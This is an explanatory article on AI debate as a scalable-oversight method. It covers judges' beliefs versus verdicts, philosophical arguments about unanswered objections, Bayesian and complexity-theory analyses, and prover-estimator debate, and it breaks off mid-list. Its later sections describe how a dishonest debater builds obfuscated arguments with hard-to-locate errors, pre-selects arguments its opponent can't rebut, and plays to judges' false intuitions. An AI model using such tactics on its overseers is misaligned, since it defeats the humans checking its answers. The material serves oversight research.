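# Whether winning a refutation changes a judge's belief in AI debate

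## How AI debate works, and the difference between refuting, winning and convincing

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know more than their supervisors. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of checking answers that the checker could not have worked out alone.

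### The problem and the protocol

Much of the training of language models relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training reinforces the kind they liked. Irving and colleagues start from the cases where this fails. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can judge others that they can't perform, such as a robot's backflip. But when an answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to find, that person's approval carries little information. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which announced the paper, gives the example of an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), if the people giving feedback can't tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches a model merely to sound truthful.

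Debate brings in a second system to point out the flaw. The alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, or too hard to assess, so the first system gets to reply, and the exchange continues until the remaining dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. The simplest version runs like this:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose, and even let them choose the same answer. Later experiments mostly assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, so that the researchers can count how often the right one wins.
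3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.
5. The debater who won the verdict gets the reward, at the other's expense. Over many debates, training strengthens whatever tends to win.

After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. Proponents hope that a system trained against an able opponent will learn to give answers that survive attack. This hope depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

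Researchers vary the details. Michael and colleagues had the two debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, then let the judge comment and ask questions between rounds and decide when to stop. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's case, and the judge's decision serves as the reward label for that answer. In every variant, the debaters' reward depends on what the judge reports at the end, and nothing in the procedure can directly check whether that report is correct or matches what the judge privately thinks.

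### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater expects no further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns.

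The judge's opinion may change with each of these statements. The judge may at first think "Bali" is obviously right, having forgotten about passports. After the objection, Alaska looks better because the judge doesn't know about expedited service. Irving and colleagues therefore don't let the debate stop as soon as the judge feels ready to decide.

Suppose a strict limit stops the debate anyway, just after Alice's objection. The record now contains a refutation of Bali. A refutation is an objection that defeats a claim and to which neither the opponent nor the judge has an answer. The verdict presumably goes to Alice. The judge's belief, meaning the probability the judge privately gives each answer, has probably moved toward Alaska, though the rules don't require it to. Yet the traveller could have reached Bali. One more statement from Bob would have changed the record, and very likely the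 verdict and the belief too, but not the facts about passports.

A variant in the same paper separates the four further. Instead of raising the passport, Alice says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues hold that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and Alice has abandoned her claim. But they also note that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. A judge could reasonably finish the transcript believing, correctly, that Hawaii is the best destination, and still have to rule for Bob. They grant that the rule is unnatural for a human discussion, in which both sides learn as they go, but they want it for fully trained debaters, who would have opened with their best answer.

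### Refuted or not, convinced or not

A judge might enter a debate favouring Bali, which is the judge's prior belief. Whether an objection to Bali stands at the end is separate from whether the judge's belief has changed, and all four combinations can occur.

| | The judge's belief changes | The judge's belief stays where it was |
|---|---|---|
| The passport objection stands | Bob has no reply, and the judge now favours Alaska. | The judge grants that Bob has no reply, and still favours Bali. |
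| Bob has answered the objection | Alice describes glaciers and long summer evenings, and the judge drifts to Alaska. | The judge accepts Bob's answer, and still favours Bali. |

The judge who grants the objection but doesn't change their mind may simply be stubborn. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument will move a judge who already believes a debater's false opening statement, and OpenAI's announcement lists judges who "will believe whatever they want to believe" as one way the method could fail. The judge may also have been persuaded by a point that the objection didn't address. Irving and colleagues describe a case in which Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice exposes only the weaker one, so the judge may go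 on believing the powerful one. But the judge may also be reasoning well. Someone who thinks "surely there is some way to hurry a passport" can't answer the objection but suspects that an answer exists, and in this example the suspicion is correct.

Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the study by Michael and colleagues, recommends a version of this behaviour. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he describes a judge who thinks debater A did a much better job than B and responded to every point B made, but still reports 50-50 because A never gave a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. He would accept many unresolved debates if the verdicts in the rest were reliable.

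The judge who drifts to Alaska because of the glaciers has been persuaded without a refutation. Persuasion here means any change in belief that the debate causes, whether through good reasons or presentation. When Michael and colleagues sorted their judges' mistakes by cause, their categories included judges won over by rhetoric and style, and judges whose false intuitions a dishonest debater had played to. But a judge can also change their mind for a good reason without a refutation. If Alice had mentioned that flights to Alaska cost half as much, she would have given the judge a good reason to reconsider without refuting the case for Bali.

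The judge is mistaken even in the top left cell of the table, where the refutation and the belief agree. Expedited service exists, but Bob didn't mention it.

### Verdict by record and verdict by belief

How much these distinctions matter depends on the judge's instructions. These may be to decide by the record of who made which arguments and who answered them, or to say what the judge now believes.

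Judges of competitive student debates decide largely on the arguments made in the round. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, guidance from a large American organiser, asks judges to take running notes of the arguments (debaters call this "flowing"), keep their own views on the topic out of the decision, and justify the result by reference to those arguments. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, an undated handout for tournament judges, states bluntly that an unanswered or "dropped" argument is "automatically considered true, even if you personally disagree with it." The rationale is fairness, because students choose neither their topic nor their side, so exposing a bad argument is the opponents' job. A team that drops an argument loses that argument but may still win the round on weightier ones, a point also made in *Debate Judge Prep Information* from NCFCA, another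 American debate league.

Suppose the judge of the holiday debate works in a passport office and knows about expedited service, but Bob never mentions it. If the judge decides only on what the debaters said, Alice wins the passport point because it was up to Bob to answer her objection, and she wins the debate if nothing else outweighs that point. The judge is still as sure of Bali as before. If the instruction had been to report a belief, the same judge would have said Bali, and Alice's objection would not have helped her, because under that instruction a refutation counts only if it changes what the judge believes.

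*Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay from a debate coaches' website, criticizes judges who vote for an argument because nobody answered it, even though they admit they don't understand it. Such a verdict can hardly reflect a change of belief about the argument, because the judge has no clear idea what the argument was.

Some AI experiments have borrowed the tournament model. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged policy debates between language models and told the debaters that "dropped arguments are considered conceded." They gave the model judges a milder instruction, to weigh how strong a dropped argument had been and how much dropping it hurt that side's case. But the judges had to decide only on the arguments in the text, without using outside knowledge. They also had to give a "confidence" from 0 to 100, which the prompt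 defined as the margin of victory, with 90 and above for a decisive win and 51 to 69 for a narrow one. A judge could therefore follow the instructions and report 95 for a side whose position it would have rated as probably false.

The original proposal falls between the two instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is the agent who said "the most useful true thing", which asks for the judge's own view of what is true. They also add rules based on the debate record. One is harsher than a tournament's, since a single exposed flaw is enough to defeat a debater, even one who made several other arguments. They need this rule because a short debate follows only one line through a very large set of possible arguments, so a debater who loses at any point on that line has to lose the debate. Where a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, they would have debaters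 state their confidence in each, so that an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated it. They also want judges to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the result no longer answers the question.

Michael and colleagues dropped that last requirement because their honest debaters sometimes made mistakes and judges could not always tell whether someone had lied. They instead asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. A judge can then treat an exposed lie as one more piece of evidence and decide how much weight to give it.

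A debater in training can learn to exploit each instruction in a different way. Telling the judge to decide by the record can reward an objection that the judge does not believe, while telling the judge to decide by belief can reward the kind of argument in the glacier example.

### Consultancy, and how studies measure belief

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge may ask questions before deciding, and is the only one who can refute the consultant. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round contained as much text as a round of debate. They meant the design as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one unreliable expert tries to satisfy one person who cannot check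 the answer. An ordinary model is presumably right more than half the time and is not instructed to deceive, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

A verdict alone reveals little about belief, so researchers also ask judges how confident they are. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people mark a claim about COVID-19 as true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate or consultancy. They counted changed answers separately from shifts in confidence toward or away from the truth. A judge who wrongly marks a claim false with confidence 80, then marks it false again with confidence 50, has moved toward the truth without changing the answer. Carro,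 Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also recorded each judge's answer and confidence before and after. On their scale 0 means "not at all confident", so a judge with a rating of 30 still leans toward the chosen answer, whereas giving that answer a 30 per cent probability on a two-answer question would mean leaning toward the other one.

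Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and used a scoring rule that rewarded honest reports. A judge who gave the correct answer a final probability p, after choosing to continue the debate t times, scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. Ignoring the small penalty for length, a judge who is privately 75 per cent sure has an expected score of about −0.81 if they report 75 per cent, but about −1.14 if they report 95 per cent, because a confident error lowers the score so much. Each debater scored log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's side, so the debaters were competing directly over the judge's stated belief. A win-or-lose verdict would not have distinguished a judge at 55 per cent from one at 95 per cent.

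They also collected a probability at each of the judge's turns, which captures changes that a before-and-after comparison can miss. In the holiday example, such a comparison would show no change for a judge who starts at 80 per cent for Bali, falls to 20 on hearing about the passport and returns to 80 on hearing about expedited service.

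## Philosophical arguments on whether an unanswerable argument should convince

The judge who grants that Bob has no reply about the passport, and still favours Bali, seems to be breaking the rule that people should accept the conclusions of sound arguments. When nobody can find a flaw in an argument, that looks like a good reason to think it sound, though philosophers have long disagreed about how good a reason it is. Some of their remarks describe what people do when they run out of replies, while others concern what people ought to do.

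### Plato and Hume on listeners who have no reply

In Book VI of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates has just led his companions, question by question, to agree that philosophers should govern the city. Adeimantus, one of them, concedes that nobody could dispute the argument. But he says that Socrates' listeners, who have little practice at question and answer, tend to think that each question leads them slightly astray and that the small errors add up until they contradict what they said at the start. He compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert has trapped. They have no move left, "yet the truth is not affected by that outcome."

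The complaint that small errors add up is a good one. Suppose a listener is 95 per cent sure of each of twenty steps, and each step could fail independently of the others. The chance that all twenty hold is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent. The listener could therefore find nothing to object to in any single step and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

Adeimantus also counters the argument with an observation that most people who stay in philosophy past their youth become cranks, and that even the best of them are useless to their cities. Socrates says he thinks this is true and offers a parable to explain how it fits with his proposal. He doesn't tell the listeners that they must give way because they have lost the exchange.

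In his notes, the translator Paul Shorey compares the passage with a line from the comic playwright Aristophanes, roughly "you won't persuade me even if you persuade me." On its own, that line could come from a careful doubter or a pig-headed one. Adeimantus differs from the pig-headed doubter because he has given reasons for his doubt.

In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, the last section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume discusses an argument he associates with George Berkeley, who held that what we call material objects exist only as perceptions in minds. The argument starts from a view philosophers of the time shared, that colour, heat and hardness are in the perceiver and not in the object. People get their idea of extension, the way an object fills space, entirely from sight and touch, and nobody can picture a shape that is neither hard nor soft,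 black nor white. So extension must be in the mind too, and nothing remains of the object except "a certain unknown, inexplicable something." Hume remarks in a note that Berkeley's arguments "admit of no answer and produce no conviction," and that their only effect is momentary amazement and confusion.

Hume is making a claim about psychology. He writes that the sceptic's principles may be impossible to refute in a lecture room, but the first trivial event of ordinary life drives the doubts away. An astronomer, by contrast, can hope to produce a conviction that lasts. If Hume is right, it matters a good deal when a researcher asks for a judge's belief. A confidence rating collected the moment a debate ends might record the judge's brief amazement and miss the return to their earlier belief.

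Someone asked the website AskPhilosophers whether Hume's remark was a succinct statement of bigotry. Burnham (2006) replied that Hume thought scepticism was rationally possible but psychologically impossible. He defended Hume's stance by saying that Hume expected reason to serve experience and was always willing to look at new empirical evidence. This defence covers a person who ignores an abstract proof that tables aren't there, but it wouldn't cover a judge who ignored an unanswered factual objection about passports.

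The note also does not by itself imply that the unmoved person is right. In the same section, Hume criticises people who have seen only one side of a question and escape the discomfort of doubt by the "obstinacy of their belief." He recommends a lasting modesty. A person who has felt the force of the sceptic's arguments should still believe in tables, but should hold opinions in general more cautiously.

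### Moore and Fantl on when holding firm is reasonable

G. E. Moore, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, argued that holding firm can be reasonable as well as natural. Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) quotes the philosopher Jim Pryor's summary of Moore's idea, which is that the presence of a hand in front of him is "more certain than any of the premises" a sceptic could use against it. If an argument is valid, its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false, so Moore must either accept the sceptic's conclusion or reject a premise. He rejects the premise because he is less sure of it than he is that the hand is there.

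Someone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to doubt its premises to some degree. Suppose they are 99 per cent sure that their hand exists and meet a valid argument, with four premises, that it doesn't. For their probabilities to be consistent, their doubts about the four premises must add up to at least 99 percentage points, so at least one premise can be no more than about 75 per cent likely. They can't consistently call every premise nearly certain, but they needn't know which one is false. Moore thought he knew which premise was false in an argument of Bertrand Russell's. He was "inclined to think" it was the claim that analogy and induction never yield certain knowledge.

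Moore's reply works better for the claim that he has hands than for most questions in AI debate, because a judge who was already more certain of the answer than of anything a debater could say would have little need for the debate.

Fantl extends the defence to controversial matters, such as whether vaccines cause autism. He calls a counterargument "apparently flawless" when a person has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling and has at most a vague hunch about what is wrong. People meet such arguments and still know that the conclusions are false. Most can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 0, for example, or in the ancient philosopher Zeno's arguments that nothing moves. Fantl adds the case of a murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. He can't explain the fingerprints, but he still knows he did it because he remembers the crime.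 Other people, who lack that memory, would think him innocent.

The harder cases are those in which many people would accept the counterargument even if they had all of one's evidence. Fantl argues that on any controversial question, clever people are building arguments for both sides, often with methods that a layperson can't check. So someone who knows a controversial truth should expect there to be an apparently flawless argument against it. If their knowledge is secure despite that expectation, meeting the argument will often change little. As he puts it, "unsurprising arguments are often impotent." He draws on the philosopher Tom Kelly, who treats the failure to find a flaw as something to explain. The argument may be sound, or the person may not be good enough at spotting flaws. Someone who settles on the second explanation keeps their belief out of modesty about their own skill.

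Fantl's view comes close to permitting people to ignore all opposing evidence. In a paradox that Gilbert Harman credited to Saul Kripke, a person knows that Tom stole a book. Any evidence that Tom didn't steal it must then be misleading, so it seems the person may disregard all such evidence in advance. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy the person's knowledge, and with it the reason for calling the evidence misleading. Fantl thinks his own view is compatible with this answer, because evidence clearing Tom would be surprising in a way that another clever argument on a controversial question would not.

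Fantl tests the point on a medical case. A surgeon diagnoses a broken bone in a patient's wrist. While waiting for a second opinion from the employer's doctor, the patient notices the X-ray on the desk, with the bone circled and a note reading "No visible fracture." Although the patient can't read X-rays, Fantl holds that the patient no longer knows the bone is broken, because such an X-ray would be surprising if it were. But the X-ray would be no reason for doubt if the patient had arrived certain that the employer's doctor would produce something, sound or not, designed to fool a layperson.

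Debaters and consultants who argue for assigned answers resemble that company doctor, because a judge who understands the setup expects a good-looking case from them whether or not the answer is true. The judge therefore learns little from the existence of the case, but may learn more from what happens when a capable opponent attacks it.

Fantl argues that a layperson's lack of skill need not count equally against the layperson's own reasons, because those reasons may rest on a different kind of evidence. Someone who can't assess a climate model may still be able to recognise that climate scientists agree, and can rely on that agreement when a lone dissenter produces a technical argument. A belief loses this protection when it rests on the same kind of evidence as the challenge. Someone who believes that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has seen one has to give up that belief on seeing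 one. By this test, the judge who suspects from experience of government offices that a passport can be expedited has some protection, while a judge who guesses at a physics problem from a shaky sense of physics has very little.

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to dismiss a counterargument and still keep one's knowledge. One reason for doubt is that an amateur who learns that the argument has shaken an expert seems to have a reason to be shaken too. Fantl accepts a similar point about onlookers, writing that they should take an argument more seriously when an expert can't expose its flaws than when a novice can't. This would apply to a judge watching a debate.

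### How much an unanswered argument is worth

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes discovering that he was a poor judge of some arguments. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. He then read several rounds of rebuttals and counter-rebuttals, but they didn't help him judge the dispute because each one seemed obviously correct too.

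He escaped by reading other cranks, some of them almost as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their competing theories explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor's tsunamis. At least three of these four explanations had to be false, yet all had seemed practically proven. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should defer to professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a good argument that they are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will say that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

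Alexander defends this by the Bayesian rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then an argument's convincingness is no evidence either way, and he should keep the belief he started with. The same rule covers the less extreme cases. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let U stand for "no rebuttal was found", which may refer to the judge's search or to the opponent's. Then

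posterior odds = prior odds × P(U if true) / P(U if false)

Suppose the judge initially gives Alice's claim that the traveller can't get a passport in time for Bali a probability of 5 per cent, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. Let U mean that no one finds a rebuttal to the claim. If the claim is true, there is no good rebuttal, but people sometimes think they have found one anyway, so let P(U if true) be 0.95. P(U if false) depends on who is looking for the rebuttal.

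Suppose first that the person looking for a flaw is the judge, who knows little about passports and would miss the flaw in a false argument of this kind 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:12 and the judge's belief from 5 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

Bob is a stronger searcher and stands to win by finding the flaw. Suppose he would miss it only 5 per cent of the time. If he says nothing, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, which makes the odds even, so the judge's belief should rise to 50 per cent.

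Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 2,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 1,900 false. The judge would find no rebuttal to 95 of the true claims and 1,140 of the false ones, so few of the claims the judge couldn't rebut would be true. Bob would also find no rebuttal to 95 of the true claims, but to only 95 of the false ones.

These invented figures show how two people can reasonably respond differently to the same unanswered argument. A judge's failure to answer an argument is weak evidence that it is sound if the judge is easy to stump, but a capable opponent's failure can be strong evidence. Once Bob has failed to find a flaw, the judge's failure adds almost nothing, because the judge would almost certainly have missed any flaw that Bob missed.

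How far the belief moves also depends on where it began:

| Judge's belief in the claim beforehand | After the judge finds no rebuttal | After the strong opponent finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 50% |
| 20% | 28% | 83% |
| 50% | 61% | 95% |

The top row is closest to Moore's position. Someone that sure the conclusion is false can watch an expert fail to answer the argument and still be right to think the argument is almost certainly wrong.

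Fantl uses the same rule to ask how probable it remains that an argument is misleading after a person has found it apparently flawless. In the passport case, that probability falls from 95 per cent to about 92 per cent when it is the judge who can't answer the argument. Fantl sets no fixed threshold for knowledge. If it were 90 per cent, a judge who knew that Alice was wrong would still know it after this drop, but if it were 94 per cent, the judge would no longer know it. He accepts that a person who only just knows something may lose that knowledge when given even weak evidence against it.

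The calculation leaves out the content of the argument. The judge has heard it as well as learning that nobody answered it, so perhaps it should count separately. Fantl answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a person solves a logic puzzle correctly and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong. They are immune but don't know it. Christensen thinks they should become much less confident, even though their reasoning was perfect. Likewise, a judge with good reason to think they can't assess a certain kind of argument should ignore how compelling its steps feel and count only the fact that they found no flaw. Philosophers dispute Christensen's verdict on the drug case, where the reasoning was competent, but it is easier to accept for a judge who actually lacks the skill.

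Finding a rebuttal can also be weak evidence against an argument. Fantl notes that people tend to find fault with arguments against what they already believe, whether or not the arguments are sound. If a judge thinks of an objection to four in ten unwelcome arguments, and the rate is the same for sound and unsound ones, then thinking of an objection is no evidence that an argument is unsound.

### Whether a better-informed AI could still correct the judge

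One objection is that if a judge always discounts arguments they can't answer, no AI can correct them by argument, however well informed it is. Yet people want scalable oversight for cases where the AI knows more than the judge. Alexander concedes a version of this objection. He writes that people who don't discount such arguments are more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

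The probability account answers part of this, because under it the judge need not discount every unanswered argument. Alexander overstates his case when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. By his Bayesian reasoning, he should stay at his prior, which for the passport judge is 5 per cent, not zero. The judge should also move a long way when a capable opponent fails to answer an argument. One unanswered argument raises the judge's belief from 5 per cent to 50, and a second raises it to 95 if Bob's chance of missing its flaw is independent of the first. The judge can reach that belief without understanding either argument well, just as a layperson can learn from experts whose work they couldn't check. Alexander relies on something similar in medicine, where he would have doctors ignore exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated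 and reviewed them.

But the judge has to know how good the opponent is. If Bob misses 5 per cent of flaws and the judge thinks he misses 60 per cent, Bob's silence raises the judge's confidence only to 7.7 per cent, and a true claim stays disbelieved. A judge who overestimated Bob would be far too easy to convince. The judge can't learn the right figure from a single transcript. Researchers would have to measure it, perhaps by giving Bob arguments with known flaws, and the result might not carry over to harder subjects. If the two debaters are copies of one model, they may also share blind spots, and the opponent would then be worst at finding the mistakes that the other debater is most likely to make.

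Debaters also choose which arguments a judge hears. Suppose a debater can test twenty false arguments in advance and bring to the debate one that the opponent can't answer. If the opponent misses each flaw 5 per cent of the time, independently, they would catch all twenty about 36 per cent of the time, so the debater would have an unanswered argument for a false claim in the other 64 per cent of cases. For a true claim, the debater would almost always have one. An unanswered argument is then less than 1.6 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, down from 19 times. The opponent's silence is therefore about as informative as the judge's own was in the passport example.

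A judge in consultancy is worse off than one in debate, since there is no opponent and the only failure to answer an argument is the judge's own. On the figures above, the judge would need seven independent unanswered arguments to go from 5 per cent confidence to more than 50. Each argument would count for less if the consultant could choose ones whose flaws this judge was likely to miss. Even a consultant that knew the truth might be unable to convince a sensible judge by argument, and would need to have earned the judge's trust in some other way.

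The judge may also start out far too sure of the wrong answer. If the judge initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 per cent, three independent failures by the strong opponent are needed to raise it above one half. The belief is still corrected, though slowly, provided that the judge revises it as the rule requires. Psychologists have measured how far people resist correction, whereas the probability account covers only how much resistance would be reasonable. The account is least useful for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments so large that neither debater can find the flaw, because even a strong opponent would usually have no reply to them, whether the claim was true or false.

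## What mathematical models of debate assume about the judge

In the passport calculation, an unanswered objection was strong evidence if Bob rarely missed a flaw and weak evidence if he often did. The original mathematical model of debate assumes the extreme case, where the opponent never misses a flaw and the judge never misjudges a step. Under these assumptions, a short exchange can settle very large questions. Researchers have since mostly studied how much of that result holds when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge makes mistakes.

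### A limited judge who makes no mistakes

Irving and colleagues took their model from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and outputs a single bit, true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough definition of a feasible computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

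How much H can decide depends on the help it gets. By itself it can decide the problems in the class called P. If a single debater hands it evidence to check, it can decide the problems in NP. Finding the factors of a large number seems to be hard, for example, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Now let Bob reply to Alice's evidence. Alice wins if she can find a statement x such that H accepts her answer to the question q whatever reply y Bob makes:

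there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play by the debaters produces the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, even though nobody could list all the possible games.

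They illustrate this by counting prime numbers in a huge range. The range from 1 to 16, which is small enough to follow by hand, contains six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then give a count for each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half, and they go on until a single number is left.

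| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4, and 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 1, and 13–16: 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 13–14: 1, and 15–16: 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15: 1, and 16: 0 | 15 |

The only remaining dispute is whether 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge had to add four pairs of numbers and test one number. A range of a million numbers would need only about 20 splits, because each split halves the range. If Alice had given the true count, she could have split it truthfully every time, and the judge would have confirmed her claim about whichever number Bob led her to.

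The judge never looks at most of the tree of claims. Checking one path through it is enough only because Bob would have chosen a false branch if there were one.

H has no belief apart from its verdict. It has no belief about the number of primes before the debate, and it can't accept that 15 isn't prime while still believing that there are seven primes. The model therefore can't represent a judge who grants the passport objection and still favours Bali. A won refutation determines H's verdict because Irving and colleagues defined H that way, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that winning one will change a person's belief.

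The theorem also lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem. For the primes, the judge can add, can test a number for primality and follows the rule that one false count defeats the total. Researchers who recruit people can give them that rule but can't make them follow it, let alone believe what it implies. Training doesn't strictly need the belief, since the right debater would still get the reward if judges applied the rule correctly but privately thought something else. But this works only where the rule leads to the right answer as reliably as it does in arithmetic. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and leave the question of whether debate works with human judges to experiments.

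### Why lying is supposed to be harder than refuting a lie

With unlimited computing power, Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. Real debaters have limits, so the case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They write that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies that neither debater could improve on by changing only their own.

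The prime game makes the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie look plausible, because Alice has to invent a false count at every split and make it fit the previous one, while Bob only has to say "left" or "right". For this to hold in other subjects, a false answer has to commit the liar to some smaller false statement. The opponent must be able to find that statement with its available computing power, and the judge must recognise it as false. The evidence must also be open to inspection. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the debaters can't reveal the coin.

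Even where refuting is easier, debaters have to learn the refutations during training and retain them. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters that have become honest could forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy they face.

### Obfuscated arguments

The best-known challenge to the central claim came from trials with human debaters and human judges. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes these debates, many of which were about physics problems. The dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To prevent evasion, for example, they made both sides state explicit claims and then pursue one of them. To counter ambiguity, they designed a rule for AI debaters that lets one side question a copy of the other saved earlier in the debate, without access to what was said later.

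After the changes, a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for the debater who built it. Making such an obfuscated argument takes little knowledge. The debater starts from the answer they have to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts it, supports it with further subclaims found in the same way, and repeats the process. If the answer is false, the debater will almost certainly have asserted several falsehoods and can use them as premises without knowing which claims are false.

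The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false because it reached the right answer by another method, but it can't tell from that which step of the argument is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors and supports this with the result of a mathematical test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none, picks a number X, and asserts that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. One of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one step of the honest proof must be wrong but that they can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because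 the judge could see that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They found no such clue in the physics debates.

A judge may see a long argument that one debater says is very unlikely to contain a flaw, while the other says a flaw is likely enough that nobody should trust it. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost any step will be correct if it is obfuscated. In one set of honest argument trees, the largest disagreement at the points where the splitting stopped was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side at such points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

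Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and, if its conclusion is false, exactly one bad step. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the bad one 98 per cent of the time. If all 20 steps are sound, a judge who started at 50 per cent should move to about 50.5 per cent. Bob can't find the bad step either, so his silence isn't the strong evidence it was in the passport calculation.

Many true conclusions need long arguments, so a judge who distrusted all long arguments would distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a feel for which methods work. Without these shortcuts, the honest argument also becomes long, and an error in any step could undermine it. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may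 not converge on the truth if obfuscated arguments are easy to make and hard to tell apart from legitimate ones.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only claims in the class MA, which theorists believe is much smaller than PSPACE. Roughly, a claim in MA has a written proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. Debate might still help people with arguments too large to follow unaided, but only if the arguments are small enough, or robust enough to a few errors, for random checking to be worthwhile.

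### Prover-estimator debate as a reply

Obfuscation works because the rules ask Bob to name a false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop that requirement and let him express doubt as a set of probabilities. An earlier discussion of debaters with realistic computing limits, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, had found that natural ways of splitting a question into parts ran into the obfuscation problem. The new protocol goes roughly as follows:

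1. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims that together support her answer.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she disputes and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.
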